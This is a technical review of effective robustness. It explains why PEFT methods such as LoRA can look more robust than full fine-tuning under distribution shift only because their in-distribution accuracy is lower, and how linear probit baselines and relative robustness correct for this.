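# Effective robustness as a control when comparing fine-tuning methods under distribution shift

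## Why a smaller accuracy drop may not mean a more robust fine-tuning method

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model handles unfamiliar data, after allowing for how well it handles familiar data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers, because a more accurate model will usually look more robust as well. The same problem arises when comparing methods of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. Retraining only a small set of the model's weights often leads to a smaller loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data than retraining all of them. This may not mean the method is more robust, because the model may just have learned the new task less well and so had lower accuracy on familiar data to begin with.

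### Ways of adapting a pretrained model

Pretraining is a long first stage of training in which a model learns general features from a large dataset, usually before anyone has chosen a particular task. It can make the model much more accurate on a later task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard image network, ResNet-50, whose accuracy on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset is 98% with pretraining and 94% without it.

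Full fine-tuning continues to train all the pretrained weights on the new task. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) lies between the two, and trains a small set of added or selected parameters while the rest stay frozen. PEFT originally appealed to people because it needs fewer resources. For example, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cut the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

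LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trained correction BA, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer entries than W₀. Adapters, as described in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019), are small trained layers inside the frozen network. Each adapter projects the features into fewer dimensions, expands them again and adds the result to the original features. Prefix tuning, proposed in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), trains a short run of vectors that sit in front of the input at every layer and affect the frozen model much as extra words in the prompt would. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the task's final layer and the bias terms, which are constants that the layers add to their outputs.

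### Source data and shifted data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the fine-tuning (or source) distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data for the same task from a different distribution. The two can differ widely. For example, one ResNet-50 scores 98% on CIFAR-10 but 82% on STL, another set of labeled photographs.

A distribution shift is natural if the test examples are unmodified but were collected at a different time, in a different place or by a different procedure. It is synthetic if someone deliberately altered existing examples, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over to natural shifts weakly or not at all. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found an exception in *The Many Faces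 of Robustness*. Training on artificially distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on artistic renditions of objects from 63.9% to 53.2%, though similar training did little for storefront photographs from another country.

Most of the image evidence on fine-tuning uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. These are the test sets that matter here:

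- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, embroidery and so on) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, contains sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.
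- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs from 200 classes, which its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later, separate attempt at the same thing.
- WILDS is a family of datasets with shifts from practical settings, such as satellite images from other years and regions or tissue slides from another hospital.
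- SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and its shifted counterparts ask the same kind of question about newer Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

### Where the usual scores disagree

Papers on robustness commonly report raw OOD accuracy, the accuracy gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy), or the retention ratio (OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy). Taori and colleagues give an example of two models that shows why the choice of metric matters. The retention ratios below are calculated from their figures.

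| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 94% |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 84% |

B's OOD accuracy is one point higher than A's, but A has a much smaller accuracy gap and a higher retention ratio. Taori and colleagues are inclined to call A the more robust model because its accuracy drops so little. They attribute the disagreement between the metrics to ID accuracy, a confounder that affects accuracy on the shifted data and differs by ten points between the two models.

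Raw OOD accuracy counts B's better general performance on the task as robustness. The accuracy gap and the retention ratio have the opposite problem, because a model can do well on them by being bad at the task. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes gets about 10% on both the source data and any shifted data. Its gap is about zero and its retention ratio is about 100%, but it isn't robust in any useful sense.

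Trained models can show the same pattern in a milder form. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and on the renditions in ImageNet-R. It got 92.1% of the photographs and 36.1% of the renditions right, a gap of 56.0 points. A model that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images with small perturbations chosen to cause mistakes, got 74.9% and 31.4%. It was less accurate on both test sets, even though its gap of 43.5 points was the smallest of all the models in the comparison and its retention ratio works out at 42%, against 39% for the ordinary model.

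Researchers still use the ratio to rank fine-tuning methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports relative degradation, which is one minus the retention ratio, on corrupted images and natural shifts such as CIFAR-10.1. By this measure, the paper's method, SAFT, beats LoRA on every benchmark. SAFT may well be more robust, but relative degradation divides by each model's own ID accuracy, so the result could also reflect a difference in how well the models fit the ID data.

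### Fine-tuning methods often end at different ID accuracies

This matters mainly because PEFT and full fine-tuning often reach different ID accuracies, although the size of the gap depends a good deal on how carefully each method is tuned.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained language models on programming and mathematics. In standard low-rank settings, LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on the target domain but kept more of the base model's performance on tasks outside it. LoRA's better retention is therefore confounded with its smaller gains on the target domain.

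Later work has found smaller differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on nine language models and four customer datasets. For each method they tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Full fine-tuning had equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning. A study that uses the same rate for both is therefore likely to leave at least one poorly fitted, which makes any robustness difference it reports hard to interpret.

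In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show how much tuning can matter. Their models had to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points of ID accuracy (averaged over the two classes) when both trained on the label alone. When they chose both learning rates by the same search on one of their two architectures, an encoder with 400 million parameters, the lead disappeared. But tuning does not always close the gap. In the image experiments of *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), separate learning rates narrowed but did not remove LoRA's deficit in test loss at the adapter sizes that save parameters.

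PEFT doesn't always score lower than full fine-tuning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained on subsets of SQuAD of increasing size, and BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on the small subsets and lower on the large ones. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP, an image model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, using 100 ImageNet photographs per class. Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% ID accuracy, and the PEFT methods ranged from 74.7% to 76.6%. Comparisons therefore have to account for the ID accuracy of each run, because one can't correct for fit by assuming that PEFT always underfits by a fixed amount.

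### Two explanations for a smaller drop

Li and Liang trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to turn tables of facts into sentences, and tested it on topics from the training data and on new ones. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. With the medium-sized model, full fine-tuning scored 64.2 on familiar topics and 27.7 on new ones, while prefix tuning scored 62.9 and 45.6. Prefix tuning therefore scored 1.3 points lower on familiar topics but 17.9 points higher on new ones. With the larger GPT-2, the gain on new topics was only 4.6 points. Li and Liang suggest that leaving the pretrained weights unchanged might help a model generalize, but they call the reason for the gain an open question.

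Two hypotheses could explain such results. The robustness hypothesis is that PEFT achieves higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning could at the same ID accuracy. The stopping-point hypothesis is that PEFT ends at a combination of ID and OOD accuracy that full fine-tuning could also reach, perhaps earlier in training or with a lower learning rate.

Suppose, using the figures of Taori and colleagues, that model A is a LoRA run with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, and model B is the end of a full fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model, with 90% and 76%. Full fine-tuning presumably passed through 80% ID accuracy on its way to 90%. If its OOD accuracy at that point was also 75%, stopping early would have matched LoRA's accuracy. If it was 70%, LoRA has a five-point advantage that early stopping does not explain. The final scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine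 which case holds. LoRA might still be the sensible choice in the first case because it takes less storage, but not because it is more robust.

Some evidence suggests that freezing weights can do more than early stopping does. Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85% vs. 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% vs. 66%). When the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, full fine-tuning didn't match the probe's OOD accuracy at any point in training, so stopping early would not have closed the gap in those runs. With weaker features, or with test data as close to the source as CIFAR-10.1 is to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning could do better than the probe. Linear probing is also much more restrictive than LoRA, so the finding may not extend to PEFT.

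*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less of the pretrained model's language ability than full fine-tuning does, even when both methods fit the new task equally well. This advantage doesn't always hold, because LoRA forgot more at large learning rates. The experiment also measured how well models kept an old skill, whereas OOD accuracy measures how well they do the new task on different data. Still, the result is some evidence that underfitting doesn't explain everything.

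Deciding between the hypotheses requires an estimate of the OOD accuracy that models with a given ID accuracy normally have. This can be estimated for many natural shifts because the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is nearly linear for ordinary models.

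## Why accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on source data

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy emerged from work on overfitting to test sets. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade. To find out whether the models had become fitted to those particular images, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and ran existing models on the old and new images.

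### The rebuilt test sets

Two graduate students on the team labeled the images for CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNetV2, the team collected candidate photographs from Flickr and paid crowd workers to pick the ones that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The team then sampled ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation set.

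Every model lost accuracy on the new images, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their new accuracies were close to a straight-line function of the old ones:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. For example, ResNet-152 had 78.3% accuracy on the original ImageNet images. The formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the network got 67.0%.

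If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. The slopes were above 1, so they gained more. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Small choices in building the test set changed accuracy substantially. When the researchers took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, rather than 11.8 points lower. Models' accuracies on the old and new images still fell along a line.

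*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. About ten workers judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool contained more poor images than ImageNet did, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set. After correcting for this bias, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

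The size of an accuracy drop depends partly on incidental details of how the test set was built. This is a good reason to compare a model with other models on the same pair of test sets rather than rely on the drop alone.

### Fitting a line to many models

Older theory gives little reason to expect models to fall on a line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. Its bounds typically have the form |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d, where d measures the distance between the two distributions. Such a bound restricts models to a band, but they could fall anywhere inside it.

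Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the tighter pattern holds. For each pair of distributions they did the following:

1. They trained many models on samples from the source distribution, varying the architecture, training set size, random seed and optimization algorithm.
2. They tested each model on held-out source data and on shifted data.
3. They transformed both accuracies, plotted each model as a point and fitted a straight line.

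Their experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to modern convolutional networks.

The third step applies the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the accuracy and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of p is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is similar. Both map 50% to zero and stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. On the probit scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, and going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.27.

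A straight line fits raw accuracies less well because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The raw CIFAR-10 formula above, for instance, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the original test set. A straight line on the probit scale becomes a curve on the raw scale that always stays between 0% and 100%. This curve looks straight over a narrow range of accuracies, but the ImageNet models covered a wide range, from 21% to 83%.

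Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared linear fits to raw and probit-transformed accuracies for these ImageNet models. The raw fit had an R² of 0.988 (the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for) and a largest error of 4.4 points. The probit fit had an R² of 0.998 and errors of at most about one point. A tiny difference in R² can therefore accompany a large difference in prediction error, and a four-point error could easily be mistaken for a difference in robustness between two fine-tuning methods. Probit and logit scales fit about equally well. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale to fit their baseline to 78 standard ImageNet models.

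These are some of the probit fits that Miller and colleagues report:

| Source data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (position and orientation of objects) | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
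| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images) | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animals in camera-trap photos), models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The wildlife fits are the weakest, at least partly because the measurements are noisy. They use macro F1, which averages the scores for each species and so gives rare species as much weight as common ones, and many species have ten or fewer test photographs. Some other shifts have no usable line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between source and shifted accuracy negative.

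Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for the shifts with tight fits, any model trained in the ordinary way on the source data alone will fall within one percentage point of the fitted line. They regard their experiments as evidence for this rather than proof.

### Training less moves a model along the line

The most relevant result for comparing fine-tuning methods concerns models that fit the source data less well. Miller and colleagues took three kinds of model (a linear classifier on the pixels, a classifier on random features, and ResNets), trained them on CIFAR-10 from scratch and tested them on CIFAR-10.2. They varied three things:

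- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings chosen before training. For the ResNets, the team varied the depth from 18 to 101 layers and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10, along with momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).
- **Training time.** They tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data.
- **Training set size.** They trained on subsets of between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

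In all three cases the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99, even though many of them had much lower ID accuracy. The same held for CINIC-10, synthetic fog and the satellite images. Taori and colleagues similarly found that cutting the number of ImageNet training images by factors of 2 to 32 lowered accuracy but had no effect on effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Cutting the number of classes also had no effect on effective robustness.

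A network partway through training has about the same OOD accuracy as a weaker network that has finished training at the same ID accuracy. Underfitting the source data should therefore not produce effective robustness by itself, at least for models trained from scratch. If fine-tuned models behaved the same way, a LoRA run that only underfitted would land on the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, and underfitting would not explain a run well above it.

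The accuracy gap is much less well behaved. Here are three ordinary models from the ImageNet experiment of Recht and colleagues, with retention ratios calculated from their figures:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method that predates deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 69% |
| AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 78% |
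| PNASNet (the highest ID accuracy) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 87% |

The gap widens and then narrows as ID accuracy rises. This is expected from a probit line, which on the raw scale becomes a curve that moves away from equal accuracy in the middle and returns to it at the ends. Underfitting a model can therefore shrink or widen the gap, depending on its starting accuracy. On this shift, underfitting would also worsen the retention ratio. Both scores change with ID accuracy even when robustness does not, but an underfitted model won't necessarily look robust on either.

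Language models show a related pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how a model's loss on training or validation data, which measures how badly it predicts text, relates to its loss on other test sets. Pretraining data affected this relationship most, while model size, the length of text the model takes in at once, and optimizer settings had little or no effect. These results are about pretraining and use loss instead of accuracy, so they are only suggestive for fine-tuning.

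At least one way of lowering ID accuracy does move a model off the line: replacing some of its answers with random guesses. Suppose a ten-class model scores 95% ID and 85% OOD, and a random half of its answers are replaced this way. Its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 47.5%. A probit line through the original model and chance (10% on both) predicts only 41% OOD accuracy at 52.5% ID accuracy, so the mixture is about six points above the line even though it is much worse than the original on both test sets. Miller and colleagues point out this exception. For the shifts with tight lines, they knew of no other large exception in 2021 among models trained only on the source data. The case is fairly artificial, but it shows that effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful.

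### Explanations based on skill and difficulty

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper by the team that built the 2019 test sets, offers a simple explanation of the line by treating a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images and the shift as a change in their proportions. This model predicts a straight line on raw accuracies, but as we have seen, a straight line fits the data better when the accuracies are probit-transformed.

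Recht and colleagues then replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty t, and each model has a skill s. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on each test set. Skill s is the same on both, so eliminating it gives a linear relationship between the two probits. With subscript 1 for the original test set and 2 for the new one, the slope is √(v₁ + 1) / √(v₂ + 1) and the offset is (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₂ + 1). If the new images are harder on average but have the same spread of difficulty, the line moves down and its slope stays at 1.

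The account's key assumption is that a single number, s, describes a model's skill on both test sets. More training, more data or a better architecture can raise s, but none changes the line relating the two accuracies. A model with effective robustness would need more skill on the shifted images than on the source images, which the assumption rules out. Recht and colleagues present the account as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

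### The Gaussian result

Miller and colleagues instead derive a line from an explicit, though very simple, distribution of data. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x consists of d numbers. Within class y, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the vector μ describes how the classes differ. The shifted data have the same form but with a new mean vector and standard deviation:

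μ′ = αμ + bΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the original difference between the classes and γ rescales the noise. Δ is a unit vector in a random direction, and b sets how far the class means move along it.

A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx, so it is correct when yθᵀx is positive. On the source data, yθᵀx is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ. This gives

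ID accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The OOD accuracy follows from the same formula with μ′ and σ′ in place of μ and σ. Substituting their definitions and taking the probit gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (b/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The second term is the deviation from that line, which depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the shift direction Δ.

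If θ is independent of Δ, this alignment is usually tiny, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is no larger than

(b/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The bound is of order d^(−1/2), so it shrinks tenfold when the number of dimensions grows 100-fold. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, b = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values, the line predicts 87.5% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 95% ID accuracy, and the typical deviation is about one percentage point.

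Training only on source data guarantees that θ is independent of Δ, because the source data contain no information about Δ. Changing the learning rate, stopping early or using fewer examples changes θ but adds no information about the direction of the shift. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding that such changes move models along the line.

Pretraining can break the assumption. If the shifted test set consists of sketches, for example, and the pretraining data also included many, the pretrained weights may already be aligned with the direction of the shift. In the simulation's setting, an alignment of only 0.03 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) would raise the OOD accuracy of the classifier above from 87.5% to about 95%. Miller and colleagues also simulated extra data by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that was closer to the shifted one. OOD accuracy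 rose and ID accuracy fell, and the models trained with each amount of extra data fell roughly on a separate line.

In real experiments, fine-tuned models sometimes share the line of models trained from scratch and sometimes don't, as the wildlife data show.

In the formula, two linear classifiers with the same ID accuracy have the same first term, so any difference in their OOD accuracy must come from their alignment with Δ. Fine-tuning on source data adds no information about Δ, but it can overwrite what the model learned about Δ in pretraining. In this simple setting, LoRA would be more robust than full fine-tuning if it preserved more of the pretrained model's alignment with Δ at the same ID accuracy, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

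Real networks are not linear classifiers on Gaussian data, although nearest-neighbor classifiers and other nonlinear models also followed the line in the simulation. The result also depends on the noise having the same variance in every direction, or at least on the shift rescaling it equally in all of them. The theoretical line has no offset, so it can't reproduce a shift that makes the data harder by lowering the whole line.

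### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra offer an explanation that doesn't assume any particular shape for the data. Their starting point is that image models tend to get the same images right. For two models, they calculate the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate model is right on an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, this would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, the dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

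Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each classifies correctly every image that the weaker ones do. The 70% model gets one batch of images right that the 60% model gets wrong, and the 80% model adds another batch of the same size. A shift makes the images in each batch more or less common. If it changes the frequency of both batches by the same factor, the two gains in OOD accuracy are equal, and the three models lie on a straight line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy.

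The factors don't have to be exactly equal. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequencies of such batches changed by factors of 0.69 to 1.38, give or take less than one percentage point. If the three models were perfectly ordered, this would put the 70% model at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Dominance probabilities of up to 5% are more realistic and raise the limit to 8.4 points. Placing the line between the models, instead of through two of them, reduces the largest error to 4.2 points.

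The argument requires both similar models and a limited shift. In one counterexample by Mania and Sra, three models make mistakes independently, and a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 puts the middle model 16.3 points off the line. In another, the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is unrestricted. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line.

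This explanation seems more realistic than the Gaussian one because researchers can check its assumptions on actual models. But its error limit of 4.2 points is much looser than the probit fit, which is accurate to one point, so it explains the rough linear trend better than the line's precision. The explanation is weaker still for CIFAR-10.1, where some rare batches became much more common and the theoretical limit is poor even though the models fit a line very well. Mania and Sra also don't explain why the models are so similar.

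Their analysis suggests two ways a model could leave the line. It might have learned from different data and correctly classify images that are much more common after the shift, or it might make different mistakes from earlier models. They guess that CLIP, trained on 400 million images, is above the ImageNetV2 line because it is unlike earlier models. Both PEFT models and fully fine-tuned models derived from CLIP could inherit this difference. Comparing which images each classifies correctly would show whether one method preserves more of it.

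## How effective robustness is calculated

To calculate effective robustness, a researcher chooses a set of baseline models, fits a function β that predicts their OOD accuracy from their ID accuracy, and subtracts β's prediction for the model of interest from that model's actual OOD accuracy.

### Choosing the baseline models

Effective robustness is measured relative to ordinary models, so Taori and colleagues fit the baseline to the 78 "standard" models among the 204 ImageNet models in their testbed. These were trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and were not designed to be robust. Most of the others either had a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, or were trained on much more data. Including them in the fit would tend to raise the baseline and hide part of the effect it is meant to reveal.

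The baseline models should also cover a wide range of ID accuracies, so that the prediction for a weak model is not extrapolated from strong ones. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen et al., 2021) adds several simple, low-accuracy classifiers for this purpose. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023), which extends the calculation to several source test sets, gets weaker models by training on random subsets of the data.

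In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy must be measured on the same classes. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so for this comparison Taori and colleagues calculated ID accuracy only on ImageNet test images from those classes.

The effective robustness of a fine-tuned model also depends on which models are used as the baseline. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch, so its effective robustness includes whatever pretraining contributes. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits its line to fully fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning then has an effective robustness of about zero on average, and a positive value means that a model does better out of distribution than fully fine-tuned models usually do at the same ID score. The same LoRA run could have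 an effective robustness well above zero with the first kind of baseline and zero with the second.

### Fitting the line

Shi and colleagues write the baseline function as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where x is ID accuracy as a fraction, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the inverse of the logit. The numbers w and b are the slope and offset of a straight line on the logit scale. Ordinary linear regression finds them. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the logits of baseline model i's ID and OOD accuracies, and ū and v̄ are their means, then

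w = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / Σ(uᵢ − ū)² and b = v̄ − w·ū.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Taking exponentials of both sides of logit(β) = w · logit(x) + b gives

β/(1 − β) = e^b · (x/(1 − x))^w.

If w is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor, e^b. If w is below 1, a given proportional improvement in the ID odds brings a smaller proportional improvement in the OOD odds.

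As a rough example, the line through the ImageNetV2 results that Recht and colleagues report for AlexNet and PNASNet has w ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48. It predicts 66.5% OOD accuracy for ResNet-152, half a percentage point below the actual figure. A proper fit uses all the baseline models. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* follows the same procedure but uses the probit instead of the logit.

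The fit is better for some shifts than for others. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, the fit to the standard models had an R² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, but 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. An individual model's deviation has to be larger to be meaningful when the fit is looser.

### Effective and relative robustness

The effective robustness of a model f is

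ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f)),

where ID(f) and OOD(f) are its two accuracies. Researchers fit the line on the logit scale but do the subtraction on ordinary accuracies, so ρ is in percentage points. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model with ρ = 3 gets three more images in every hundred right than an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would.

Each value of ρ applies to one model under one shift. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with JPEG compression artifacts, and its ρ was 5.4 points on YTBB-Robust but −0.2 on ImageNetV2. Some papers, such as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), average OOD accuracy over several ImageNet shifts before fitting the line. This gives one number per model but can hide such differences between shifts.

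A high ρ is not enough to make a method worth using, because an intervention could raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is the model with an intervention and f is the same model without it,

τ(f′) = OOD(f′) − OOD(f).

When comparing fine-tuning methods, it makes sense to take full fine-tuning as f and a PEFT run from the same pretrained model as f′. Substituting the definition of ρ for each model gives

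τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(ID(f′)) − β(ID(f))].

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts from the change in ID accuracy.

Taori and colleagues ask for both ρ and τ to be positive. If only τ is positive, the intervention may just have produced a better model overall, as longer training might. If only ρ is positive, the model does better on the shifted data than its ID accuracy would suggest, but the original model is still the better choice for accuracy on that data.

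### What the ImageNet testbed found

Few models in the testbed had a clearly positive ρ on ImageNetV2. Among those more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. This table shows three of them and some useful comparisons, all from Taori and colleagues:

| Model | Training data | ID accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
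| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (one of several) | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same Google collection | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Standard ImageNet | 69.8% | +1.0 |
| ResNet-50, blurred images | ImageNet with defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.3 |

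The ResNet-152 and the ordinary ResNet-50 have almost the same ID accuracy, so the baseline predicts almost the same OOD accuracy for both. The 2.9-point difference in ρ therefore comes almost entirely from their actual accuracy on ImageNetV2. But more data doesn't guarantee robustness, as the ResNet-101 shows.

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are both standard models used to fit the line, but they lie about a point from it in opposite directions. An effect of one point is therefore no larger than the normal scatter on this shift, even though the fit is excellent. Andreassen and colleagues call models with a ρ above one point "exceedingly rare". In Taori and colleagues' list for ImageNetV2, about one model in ten exceeds one point, and more than half of those were trained on extra data.

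The last row of the table shows why ρ should be read alongside τ. The ResNet-50 trained on blurred images classifies fewer than a third of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, yet its ρ is slightly higher than that of NoisyStudent, the most accurate model in the testbed. Its τ relative to a normal ResNet-50 is far below zero.

Adversarial training shows the same problem on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a shift where its benefit is real. The dataset consists of short runs of similar video frames. ID accuracy is measured on one chosen frame from each run, and a model counts as correct on the shifted test only if it correctly classifies that frame and all the similar frames nearby, up to 20 of them. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. The ones based on a ResNet-50, which Taori and colleagues could compare with an ordinary version of the same network, had an average ρ of 4.3 points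 but an average τ of −8.5 points.

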